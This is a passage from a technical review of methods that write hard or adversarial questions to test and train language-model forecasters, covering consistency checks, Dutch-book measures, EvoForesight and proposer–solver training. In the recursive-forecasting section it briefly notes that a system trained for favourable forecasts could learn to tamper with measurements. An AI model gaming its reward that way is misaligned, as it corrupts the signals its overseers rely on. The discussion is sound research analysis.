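|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.71 |

A violation of 0.62 is large. If the target assigned 50% to the early election and 40% to the government losing it, a violation of this size would require it to assign about 56% to both happening, which is more than it assigned to the election alone.

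The violation levels are partly inflated by selection, because the search kept questions on which the measured violation happened to be high. Averaging five forecasts reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. New forecasts on the same questions would show how much of each violation persists. The difference between the two writers is stronger evidence than the levels themselves, because both writers worked to the same threshold.

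A high violation can also come from a faulty question. GPT-4o-mini wrote one question asking whether, given that Facebook implements a fact-checking mechanism, "misinformation cases" on social media will fall by more than 15% by 2030 according to Pew Research. The question doesn't define a case, and Pew may never publish such a count. These faults don't prevent scoring, because nobody has to resolve the question. But if the target interprets "cases" one way in the conditional question and another way in the joint one, its forecasts may violate the multiplication rule even though each is reasonable.

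The same happens if the third question isn't exactly the combination of the first two. Paleka and colleagues used a separate model call to reject such sets. A question writer rewarded for violations would gain from any faulty sets that this check missed. For the forecasting questions, Brown and colleagues list the same two models as question writers and judges. They also describe their datasets as small and noisy compared with standard benchmarks. One run takes about a million input tokens and yields around 50 successful questions.

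Even a sound check doesn't show which of its three forecasts is wrong. Sonnet's forecasts about quantum computing may fail to multiply as they should because it overstates the link with general AI or misjudges one of the two events on its own. The verbal description is a hypothesis, and testing it requires a reference forecaster, or new questions on the subject and their outcomes.

Questions written against strong models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally also exposed inconsistencies in weaker ones, which suggests that the models share many errors. OpenAI's o1-mini was an exception, because questions aimed at it were unusually easy, even for much weaker models. Brown and colleagues suspect that o1-mini was a poor forecaster despite its good results on other benchmarks. If so, a search that starts from a weak target may find mistakes that stronger models do not make.

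Step 2 assumes that seeing the target's reasoning helps the question writer. In separate tests, seeing it led to harder questions about legal reasoning, but not about common misconceptions or politeness. Brown and colleagues don't report the same comparison for forecasting.

### Newer models

The models in the experiments above date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the chances that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee with a Dutch book, a set of bets that profits whatever happens. This calculation used all 14 forecasts together instead of checking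 one consistency rule at a time.

In one case, a model gave a 40.0% probability to a moderate fall, 38.3% to a moderate rise, and 81.7% to one or the other. The last figure should have been 78.3%, the sum of the other two. A trader who split a dollar equally among three bets would make 1.1 cents.

Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for gpt-oss-120b to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

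How the questions were asked affected gpt-oss-120b's consistency more than chance did. The model gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time, so averaging hardly helped. Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the inconsistency. It became far worse after adding either a line expressing optimism or one in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Irrelevant details could raise the profit tenfold. A question writer could therefore produce large violations by adding distracting remarks, without finding any subject that the target misunderstands. The writer would need to use a fixed format to rule this out.

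Consistency checks also work for events years away. When Andrews and Sarkar asked gpt-oss-120b about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, higher than when they asked about the next day.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, is more favourable to the models. It reports that most of them correctly handle markets whose outcomes exclude each other or where one outcome implies another, and describes this ability as largely mature. Those relations are simpler than conditional probabilities, and forecasts in the stock experiment were also less consistent when questions linked two stocks or several days. Simple checks may therefore find few errors in current models while harder ones still expose some.

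### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency checks don't need outcomes, so they could provide an unlimited training signal. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalizing a model by the profit a trader could guarantee by trading against it. Andrews stresses that this can only supplement other training, because a perfectly consistent model may still have very inaccurate beliefs. For example, a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would pass every check.

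In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tried such a penalty on factual claims, such as which of two mountains is higher, rather than on forecasts. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, received both the penalty and ordinary training on true and false claims. Over four runs, the typical profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003 per unit staked.

But two of the four runs failed badly. A model could become consistent without being informative, either by giving 50% to every question or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but were no longer related to the truth.

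Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims with known answers. Over ten runs, the typical profit fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts averaged 85%, compared with 83% when training used neither penalty. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Training was less stable with a larger model of 7 billion parameters, where one run in four still collapsed.

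In another experiment, the adversary was a small network that had to learn which of eight bets were profitable. Four were genuine opportunities and four were decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine ones, up from about 50%, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as before. Unlike a question writer, which has to compose its own questions, this adversary chose from a prepared list.

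Training on outcomes can also improve consistency. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions without rewarding consistency, the profit from violations fell by 75% for the rule on joint events, by 67% for the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies, and by 33% for paraphrases, but consistency on negation got worse.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that common methods of improving calibration left logical violations unchanged. Models also gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time.

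These checks may miss some of the most useful errors to correct. For example, a target that overestimates the chance that announced plans will go ahead will pass every check if it underestimates their chance of failing by the same amount and its conditional forecasts multiply correctly.

### Comparing a forecast with the model's next one

A forecaster's own later forecasts offer another early signal. *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes using these later forecasts to train long-range forecasting. The proposal is for models that seek only near-term rewards. Such a model has no incentive to work hard on a three-month forecast if trainers grade the forecast immediately on how convincing it looks.

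For an election on November 7, the chain would start on August 7, when the model predicts the answer it will give on September 7. On September 7, it predicts the forecast it will make on October 7, and on October 7 it forecasts the election. Trainers score each of the first two answers against the next one and the last against the election result, so every answer gets a grade within about a month.

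If each later forecast is an honest estimate, the best prediction of it is also an honest estimate, so in theory the incentive extends to the earlier forecasts. The method resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique in which a program updates its estimate of a situation using its own estimate of the next one. Arun proposes the method but reports no experiments.

The post sets several conditions. The last step must use the real outcome, because otherwise the model could predict anything as long as its later answers agreed. Developers must still control the rewards when that outcome is known, and the model must believe they will apply them. The forecast must not influence the event, as a published election forecast might. Developers also should not train another system to produce favourable forecasts, since that system could learn to tamper with the measurements instead.

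A shared bias can grow along the chain of forecasts. If the model predicts that its October forecast will be too optimistic, matching that forecast means giving the same optimistic figure in September, and the model may add more optimism. Arun expects training to correct the added optimism, because it makes the prediction miss the next forecast.

A question writer could use the same comparison to look for weak spots, but its reward would have to depend on average shifts in one direction. A reward for any large change would lead it to choose questions on which important news was about to arrive. Even average shifts would not reveal an error that persists. If a model's August and September forecasts in some category both average 60% when the right figure is 40%, the error will not show up until the events resolve.

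## What happened when a forecasting system aimed new questions at its own errors?

Some errors pass every consistency check and appear only when events resolve. EvoForesight, which Chen and colleagues presented in October 2026, responds to such errors by writing more questions of the kinds its forecaster got wrong. It is the most direct test so far of adversarial question generation in forecasting. The new questions were harder, and training on them brought small gains. But it is unclear how much of the added difficulty reflected errors the forecaster could correct, or whether the targeting caused the gains.

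### The writer, the forecaster and the learner

EvoForesight has three parts, named Prometheus, Branchus and Athena. Each day, Prometheus collects news from 125 websites and writes questions about events due within 24 hours. It fills in templates from calendars and schedules, and uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to browse for developing stories and draft questions about them. It then removes duplicates and keeps at most two questions per event. After the events, Codex looks up what happened and scores the forecasts.

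Branchus is the target forecaster. Its search team of language-model agents gathers evidence while a question is still open, and the system saves everything the agents find. Its predict team reads several of these saved investigations and gives the final probabilities without searching the web. Chen and colleagues can therefore retrain the predict team after the event without letting it look up the answer.

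Athena, the part that learns, retrains the predict team, writes reusable advice for the forecaster, and writes guidance for Prometheus about what to ask next. Chen and colleagues call each piece of advice a "skill".

One skill came from a question about a drug for a rare bone disease. The US Food and Drug Administration was due to decide on it by Saturday, September 26, 2026, and the question asked what news would be public by 10:30 on Friday night. The forecaster found that in similar cases, companies had announced all six approvals by the Friday but only two of the six rejections, so no news on Friday night would most likely mean an unannounced rejection. Athena turned this into a general rule to forecast the decision and the chance of a timely announcement separately.

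Using a skill of this kind, the forecaster put the probability that the company would announce an approval at 56%, up from 52%. The company announced the approval at seven that evening. The higher forecast scored better, but one outcome isn't enough to show that 56% was the better forecast.

### From errors to new questions

Once an event resolves, the forecast gets a reward r of 1 if the option with the highest probability was the one that happened, and 0 if not. Athena sorts the questions into categories by their answer type and other features, then calculates an error rate for each category c:

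ρ(c) = average of (1 − r) over the resolved questions in c.

For example, if the forecaster's top answer was right on 30 of 50 threshold questions, the error rate for that category is 0.40. The other categories include numerical forecasts, market prices, changing rankings and highly variable events.

A language model receives these error rates and the number of questions behind each one, then writes guidance for the worst categories. The guidance covers how to find suitable events and build questions about them, and what quality rules to follow. The model's instructions are to allow for small samples and keep every question objectively verifiable. Prometheus applies the guidance to its next batch. When those events resolve, Athena updates the error rates and the cycle repeats.

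Chen and colleagues ran the question writer on the same sources with and without the guidance to show its effect. One source was the start list for the women's 77 kg weightlifting final at the 2026 Asian Games. Five lifters had declared entry totals, and He Renxiu of China led with 255 kg, 10 kg more than anyone else. Without the guidance, the question writer generated a question about who would win the gold medal. With the guidance, it generated a question about the winner's total in kilograms and included the Asian Games standard of 268 kg as a reference point.

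In another example, the writer had a week of air-quality readings from Delhi. It asked whether the next reading would be 0–100, 101–200 or above 200 when it had no guidance, and asked for the exact number when it did. Chen and colleagues say that recent readings made the middle band almost certain. But the last of the seven readings they list was 78, in the lowest band, so the answer to the original question was less certain than they suggest.

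The guidance also made the writer more selective. On events that both runs covered, it wrote an average of 1.29 questions per event, down from 2.15.

Research could still help with the new questions, since a forecaster who looked up the lifters' recent results should come closer to the winning total than one who didn't. But nobody can foresee every missed lift, so even the best forecast would usually be off by a few kilograms.

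### Why were the new questions harder?

Chen and colleagues gave the same version of the forecaster questions written with the original guidance and with the targeted guidance. Accuracy, the share of questions on which its top answer was right, fell from 0.60 to 0.53. The Brier score rose from 0.52 to 0.58. (They add up the squared errors over all the answer options, so their score runs from 0 to 2.)

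They also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures whether a forecaster is more confident when it is right. AUROC is the probability that the forecaster was more confident about a randomly chosen question it got right than about a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 1 if the forecaster was more confident about every question it got right than about any it got wrong.

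AUROC was 0.678 on the original questions and 0.68 on the targeted ones. Chen and colleagues argue that AUROC would have fallen towards 0.5 if the targeted questions were impossible to predict. They conclude that these questions are "genuinely harder yet answerable".

The argument rules out a batch made up entirely of coin flips, but the targeted questions could still have been harder only because their outcomes were more uncertain. Suppose a forecaster that always gives the correct probabilities answers two sets of four-option questions. Only half the questions in each set are fairly predictable.

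| | Original set | Targeted set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities, predictable half | 77%, 8%, 8%, 7% | 71%, 10%, 10%, 9% |
| Correct probabilities, unpredictable half | 43%, 35%, 20%, 2% | 35%, 33%, 27%, 5% |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Brier score | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Correctable error | 0 | 0 |

In the original set, 64% of the right answers and 29% of the wrong ones come from the predictable half. If we pair a right answer with a wrong one at random, the right one is more confident 46% of the time and equally confident 44% of the time. AUROC counts ties as half, so it is 0.46 + 0.22 = 0.68.

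The imaginary forecaster matches all the reported scores with no correctable error. The real forecaster was surely not perfect, and the scores would also fit a forecaster whose correctable error had grown. AUROC can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If the forecaster had said 95% instead of 77%, and 60% instead of 43%, it would have been badly overconfident with the same AUROC.

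A simple, more informative check would be to compare the forecaster's average confidence with its accuracy on each set. Chen and colleagues define a measure of calibration error in an appendix but don't report it for this comparison. They also don't report whether stronger models did better than weaker ones on the targeted questions, which Bosse and colleagues checked for their own questions. If a stronger model with the same evidence scored much better, at least some of the error would be correctable.

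Faulty questions could also have added to the difficulty. *LongZero* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason over long documents, reports that the questions a model always got wrong were often defective. Prometheus's specification makes source links and resolution rules optional, and Chen and colleagues give no error rate for Codex's resolutions. Any wrong outcomes Codex recorded would also distort the category error rates.

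Chance could also explain the fall from 0.60 to 0.53, because Chen and colleagues don't say how many questions were in each set. If the questions are independent, each set would need about 380 for the fall to reach 1.96 standard errors. Prometheus is meant to produce 50 questions a day, some of them numeric, so each set would take more than a week to collect. The accuracies in the system's main comparison of models are all consistent with a test of 256 multiple-choice questions. With two sets of that size, the fall would be 1.6 standard errors.

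### What a right-or-wrong score misses

The error rate that guides the question writer has a similar problem, because it counts every wrong top answer equally, whether the forecaster made a mistake or the event was hard to predict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single error may only reflect an event's uncertainty, and they tell the model that writes the guidance to treat the rates as signs of difficulty rather than proof of bad reasoning. A larger sample makes the error rate more precise but doesn't remove the errors that come from unavoidable uncertainty.

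Numeric questions may look weak for this reason alone. Suppose the most likely winning total in the weightlifting final had an 8% chance, and a perfect forecaster named it. If only an exact match counted as right, the forecaster would be wrong 92% of the time. If the favourite in the original question had a 90% chance, the same forecaster would be wrong only 10% of the time. The guidance would favour numeric questions however well the forecaster handled them.

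Chen and colleagues don't explain how they apply the 0/1 reward to numeric answers, and some tolerance for near misses would reduce this bias. They may also have used more than one reward. In the FDA example, they report rewards of 0.827 and 0.854 for the two forecasts, although both had the right top answer and should have received 1 under the 0/1 reward. These rewards equal 1 minus half the Brier score. An error rate based on that reward would account for the probabilities but would still include irreducible uncertainty.

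Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't detect overconfidence, because it scores forecasts only as right or wrong. Suppose the forecaster gives 95% to events in one category that happen 70% of the time. Its error rate there is only 30%, but overconfidence adds a correctable error of (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625 per question to its usual yes-or-no Brier score. In another category, it correctly gives even contests 50%. The question writer would target this second category because its error rate is 50%, even though the forecasts there need no correction.

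In experiments with *ALPHABET*, Ye and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their spread within each group, as Levy's training did, made the probabilities worse but left accuracy largely unchanged. They attribute the harm to the spread, which can depend on which outcome occurs. Suppose the correct probabilities are 70% and 30%, and the forecasts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 if the likelier outcome happens and 0.2 if the other does. Dividing by the spread changes the outcomes' weights to 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so training pushes the forecast for the likelier outcome towards 7/8.5, or about 82%.

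EvoForesight's reinforcement learning also divides by the spread, and its 0/1 reward does not directly reward the forecaster for honest probabilities. A correct top answer gets the same reward at 51% as at 99%. If training made the forecaster overconfident without changing its top answers, the category error rates would stay the same and the question writer would not adjust its questions.

The difficulty comparison also leaves out numeric questions, because Chen and colleagues define accuracy, Brier score and AUROC only for multiple-choice questions. The targeted questions given as examples, about the weightlifting total and Delhi's air quality, are both numeric. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much harder the numeric questions became, or whether the forecaster was poor at them to begin with.

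### Did training on the harder questions help?

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the forecaster on the targeted questions and compared it with a version given their ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions learned to imitate forecasting records that had led to successful predictions. The version trained on targeted questions did better on all four measures they report. Its Brier score was 1.6% lower and its AUROC was 2.7% higher.

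The other two measures are for numeric forecasts. The targeted version improved by 1.0% on relative WIS (weighted interval score), which favors narrow ranges that contain the right answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range of 250–262 kg for the weightlifting total, and the winner lifts 265 kg. The penalty is 12 for the range's width plus 20 for each of the 3 kg by which it missed, or 72 in total. A wider range of 245–270 kg would have a penalty of only 25. The final score combines the penalties for several such ranges with the error of the median forecast. The targeted version also improved by 4.0% on a median percentage error, which measures how far the forecaster's best estimate typically was from the result.

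These gains are small. If the ordinary version's Brier score was 0.63, about what one of the fine-tuned models scored elsewhere in the paper, a 1.6% improvement is about 0.01. A gap that small would need about 1,540 questions to reach statistical significance, if the differences on individual questions vary as much as in the earlier sample-size example. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of test questions or any measure of uncertainty for this comparison. All four measures improved, which is encouraging, but they are not four independent tests because they come from the same two models, and the Brier score and AUROC also use the same answers.

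They also don't report whether both versions trained on the same number of questions. If the targeted version had more, the extra data could explain its advantage. Its training set may also have contained a larger share of numeric questions, which would improve numeric forecasts even if they weren't a weakness. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same number and format of questions and vary only whether information about past errors was used to generate them.

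A control of equal size could match either the number of questions or the number of successful records, and it would have to specify which. With one attempt per question, a forecaster that is right 60% of the time produces 600 successful records from 1,000 questions, while one that is right 53% of the time produces 530. If Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of questions and one attempt at each, the targeted version did better despite learning from fewer examples, which would make the result more impressive. But more of its successes would have been lucky. When the best available answer has only a 35% chance, getting it right is weak evidence of good reasoning. Imitating the successes also selects training examples by their outcomes, and if success only requires the top answer to be right, it doesn't correct overconfidence.

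Targeting also slightly enlarged the library of skills. From 262 forecasting records, Athena extracted 1,403 skills with targeted questions and 1,312 without, an increase of 7%. The number of subject areas rose from 320 to 337, and the number of specific tasks from 331 to 357. Chen and colleagues describe both results as coming from the same pool of records, so it is unclear how Athena used the targeted questions. They also report 479 subject areas for another library built from 262 records, and they don't explain this difference, which is much larger than the one they attribute to targeting. They don't report whether the larger library led to better forecasts.

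The system is designed to run in repeated rounds, with the retrained forecaster's new errors guiding the next batch of questions. But Chen and colleagues report only one step for the targeted questions, from the original guidance to the evolved guidance. They don't show that the forecaster improved in the targeted categories, that its errors then moved elsewhere, or that a further batch brought another gain.

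How quickly those rounds can run depends on how soon their questions resolve. EvoForesight's questions are mainly about the next day, so its question writer can get feedback daily. Chen and colleagues point out that rounds would be slow and costly if questions took months to resolve. With questions about plans due in three months, four rounds would take at least a year. Their results therefore provide little evidence about targeting errors in longer-range forecasts.

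### Results that don't test the targeting

EvoForesight's best-known result is its ranking on FutureX, a public leaderboard that scores predictions about the coming week. Its forecaster came first in three consecutive weeks in August and September 2026 and was among the strongest in a fourth. The forecaster combined a base model with a search team, skills and other improvements, so its rank doesn't show what the targeted questions contributed.

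Chen and colleagues describe their system's lead as an improvement of up to 195% in rating. That figure matches the leaderboard for the week of August 17, when their system was rated 1.15 and the runner-up 0.39. The ratings come from a model of head-to-head results with an arbitrary zero point, so percentage differences between them mean little. Their system's average score was 53.59, and the runner-up's was 51.71.

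Chen and colleagues switched off the targeting for their own comparison of models and forecasting systems, to keep the questions unbiased. The forecaster again did well, earning the highest overall rating of 23 systems when built on Qwen3.8-Max. Its lead over other systems using the same model was clearest on numeric questions, where its relative WIS was 0.737 and the next best was 0.871. On multiple-choice questions, its Brier score was 0.336 and the next best was 0.343.

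They also published forecasts of the 2026 Nobel Prizes before the announcements. Branchus was the only system in their comparison to list the physics winner, Francis Halzen. It listed him in one of three runs, with a probability of about 1%, and still scored worse than a forecaster that named nobody.

Without targeting, the skill library improved forecasts, but each round added a smaller gain than the last. The Brier score fell from a baseline of 0.135 to 0.128 with 88 records in the pool, 0.123 with 186 and 0.122 with 262. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first skills captured the most common patterns, while later ones covered subjects that rarely came up in the test.

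Adding ordinary training questions also helped. One small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, improved from a Brier score of 0.651 to 0.636 after one round of fine-tuning and to 0.630 after a second, as its training set grew from 600 to 1,000 questions. Comparing the targeted questions with an equal number of ordinary ones is therefore especially important, because a few hundred extra examples can apparently change the score by about as much as the targeting did.

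### How other forecasting systems choose their questions

Other forecasting systems from 2026 select or reuse questions differently. *Forecast-Dojo*, an environment by Ye and colleagues, replays past events to train and test forecasters. In a first training test, they trained a smaller model to imitate a larger model's records on 1,028 events, all chosen to fall after the smaller model's release. On 230 new events, the smaller model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749. The 95% interval for the improvement was 0.139 to 0.214, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. After training, the model also made 3.7 research tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4.

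*ALPHABET* gets more training from each event by asking about it on several dates. Ye and colleagues turned the same number of events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, nearly four per event. The model searched for evidence available on each date and received a score based on the eventual outcome. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions from *Forecast-Dojo* and from 0.612 to 0.528 on questions from FutureX. Training on several dates per event also worked better than training on one.

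These improvements of 14% to 19% are much larger than the 1.6% from EvoForesight's targeted questions, but they compare a trained model with an untrained one, whereas the 1.6% is an additional gain over ordinary fine-tuning. They show how much a forecaster can learn from real events before anyone targets its errors. Training could also combine the two approaches by choosing events that target the forecaster's errors and using several dates per event.

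A system can also learn from its failures without changing the questions. *ForecastCompass* (2026) describes an agent that reasons about a question again after the event, using the later evidence. Comparing the new reasoning with the original forecast shows what went well or badly, and the lessons go into a memory that guides later forecasts.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily cycle much like EvoForesight's. The system writes questions from 72 websites, waits a day for the outcomes and updates the forecaster. It produces an average of 2,047 candidate questions a day and keeps 500, chosen to balance subjects and avoid near-duplicates rather than to find difficult questions. They report that accuracy, probability scores and calibration improved over successive rounds for three open models.

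Han and colleagues discard about three-quarters of their candidate questions, so they could test targeting without writing new ones. They could train one forecaster on the 500 questions where its probabilities differed most from a reference forecaster's, and an identical copy on the 500 that the system would normally choose.

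## How much does training gain from such questions in mathematics, search and other tasks?

Training on targeted questions improved EvoForesight's Brier score by 1.6%, but an equal number of ordinary questions might have improved it as much. Researchers have run clearer experiments in mathematics, web search and law, where they can check an answer without waiting for an event. These experiments are only indirect evidence about forecasters, but they show how much targeting can add to ordinary training and what tends to go wrong when the cycle of generating questions and training on them repeats.

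Most of them use proposer–solver training, in which trainers reward one model for writing problems that are hard for a second model, and reward the second model for solving them.

### The training loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a version in *R-Zero* that several later systems build on. It starts with two copies of the same language model. One becomes the proposer, which Huang and colleagues call the challenger, and the other becomes the solver. Each round has four steps:

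1. The trainers freeze the solver. The proposer writes maths problems, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the answers match it.
2. After five updates, the trainers freeze the proposer and have it write 8,000 new problems.
3. The solver answers each of these ten times. The trainers keep a problem only if three to seven of the answers match the most common one.
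4. The solver trains on the remaining problems for 15 updates. It earns 1 for giving the most common answer and 0 for any other.

The next round uses the improved solver, so the proposer has to find new problems.

Nobody supplies the correct answers. If six of the ten answers to a problem are 12, the solver trains to answer 12, even if that is wrong. The filter removes some bad problems, since widely scattered answers often mean a problem is ambiguous. A separate penalty discourages repetition. If a quarter of the problems in a batch are close copies of each other, each loses 0.25 from a maximum reward of 1.

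### Why the hardest questions teach the least

Problems that the solver gets right half the time are rewarded over those it always gets wrong because the solver learns only when its attempts score differently. Like the forecasters described earlier, it makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the scores equal the average and there is nothing to reinforce.

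Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The average reward is p, and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, and greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half.

A simple model shows why the variance matters for learning. One adjustable number θ sets the success rate p through the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training moves θ in proportion to the curve's slope, p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. The average update is therefore largest at a success rate of one half and is zero at 0 and 1.

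Many trainers also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the average update to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A problem with a 10% success rate then produces an update 60% as large as one with a 50% success rate, instead of 36%. But the update is still zero at success rates of 0% and 100%, and at a 1% success rate, all eight attempts in a group of eight fail 92% of the time.

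Huang and colleagues justify their reward with a related result, a lower bound on how far the solver is from the best possible one. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is zero for a problem that the solver never solves, though the actual gap may still be large. A solver that fails every question on a topic may have the most to learn, and could learn from a worked answer, but not by comparing its own failures with each other.

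Partial credit is one way to learn from a question when every attempt fails. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) build search questions from chains of linked entities, such as Einstein, ETH Zurich, Zurich, Switzerland and Bern. If the answer is Bern, a failed attempt can earn up to 0.3 for mentioning the earlier entities. Failed attempts that mention more of them then score above the average, so training can reinforce those attempts. For one model, partial credit raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 55.2 to 56.1. Mentioning the entities is a rough guide to success, because its correlation with answering correctly reached only 0.16.

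### How to reward the proposer

The simplest reward is one minus the solver's success rate. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) use it in *Search Self-play* to train agents that search the web. This reward is highest for questions that nobody can answer, so they also check that each question has an answer. Their proposer starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, and searches for facts from which to build a question. The solver then has to answer without searching, using the proposer's search results mixed with some unrelated documents. Only questions that pass this check are used for training. A question can pass even if the solver cannot find the answer on its own, so the questions with the highest reward may still teach it nothing.

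Huang and colleagues instead reward a question by how close p is to 50%, using the formula 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common one. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different curve that also peaks at 50%. Its proposer takes each question and its answer from a real document that the solver can't see, so p is the share of the solver's answers that match the document.

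| Solver's success rate | Variance | One minus success rate | R-Zero reward | SPICE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

A success rate near 50% doesn't prove that a question is useful. A solver that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time, which would earn SPICE's proposer a reward of 0.82. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward for measuring only how confused the solver is. *SearchMaster* (2026) similarly argues that a search agent's success rate doesn't show whether a question required more than a shallow lookup.

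*Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds a reward for disagreement among three solvers. Two are the same Qwen model with different amounts of randomness, and the third is a Llama model. Each solver answers ten times, and the reward compares their most common answers. It is 0 if all three match, 0.58 if one differs and 1 if all differ. This can find problems that a single solver's uncertainty would miss. If a Qwen solver answers 12 every time and the Llama solver answers 15 every time, R-Zero's reward for the Qwen solver alone would be 0.

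Disagreement has the limits discussed earlier, since solvers can share an error. It can also be high just because one solver is weaker. If 12 is the correct answer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.58 for a problem that the Qwen solver already solves reliably.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses one measure to train the proposer and another to choose the solver's tasks. A judge model scores the solver's answers from 0 to 1, and the proposer's reward is one minus the average score. The trainers then generate a larger pool of tasks and keep those on which the solver's scores vary most. The proposer may still learn to write hopeless tasks, but few of them should reach the solver, because its answers to them would all get similarly low scores.

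### Gains over ordinary questions

A solver may improve by practising on any reasonable problems, so only a comparison with ordinary questions shows what targeting adds. Huang and colleagues made this comparison by training a solver on problems from an untrained proposer. They prompted the proposer to write problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, so even the "ordinary" problems were meant to be hard. The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

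| Model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the proposer added 4.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.5 to 1.8 points for the other models. For Qwen3-8B, about two-thirds of the total gain came from ordinary problems.

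The *R-Zero* project page gives slightly different averages, but shows the scores after each round. After one round, models trained on the targeted problems scored higher than those trained on ordinary ones, by 3.7 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. This is the fairest comparison, because later scores also reflect more training. The next two rounds added only 1.0 and 1.3 points, respectively. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the untrained proposer's problems passed the filter, so the two sets of problems may have differed in size or variety as well as difficulty.

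Qwen3-4B scored nearly as well after training on self-written problems as it did after training on maths problems with human-provided answers. It averaged 49.9 with the self-written problems (R-Zero), 50.6 with the human-provided answers and 51.0 with both.

The largest measured advantage over ordinary questions comes from law. In *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to interpret three contracts from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The small model and a stronger one, GPT-4o-mini, both read a contract and answer the same question. A third model scores how wrong the small model's answer is and suggests a change to the question that would widen the gap between the two answers. After several revisions, the small model trains to imitate the stronger model's answers. This method can use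 questions that the small model always fails, because the stronger model provides a good answer to learn from.

| Training data | Tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| Paraphrases | 149,000 | 71.9% |
| Ordinary questions | 147,000 | 75.8% |
| Text about entities in the contracts and their relations | 6.7 million | 79.6% |
| Adversarial questions | 96,000 | 82.7% |

A strong model wrote the ordinary questions; it was told to make them challenging but didn't see the small model's answers. These questions raised accuracy by 6.3 points, and the adversarial questions raised it by another 6.9 with about a third fewer tokens. With 491 test questions, the 6.9-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors, even if we treat the two models' results as independent. More rounds of revision also raised accuracy. But the experiment covered only three contracts and one small model,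 and Grari and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

Their worked example also suggests that some questions became harder mainly by becoming longer. An early version asks about the risks and benefits of a contract's confidentiality provisions. Two revisions later, it also asks for comparisons with standards in healthcare and technology, contrasting scenarios, and the long-term consequences of a breach. Much of that isn't in the contract. Over the revisions shown, the small model's error score rose only from 0.5 to 0.6.

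In SPICE, Liu and colleagues found that the solver improved more slowly when they didn't train the proposer. SPICE also did better than training the solver on questions from Qwen3-32B, a much larger, fixed proposer. Evidently, a solver can gain more from a proposer that adapts to it than from a stronger, fixed one.

### Gains over untrained models

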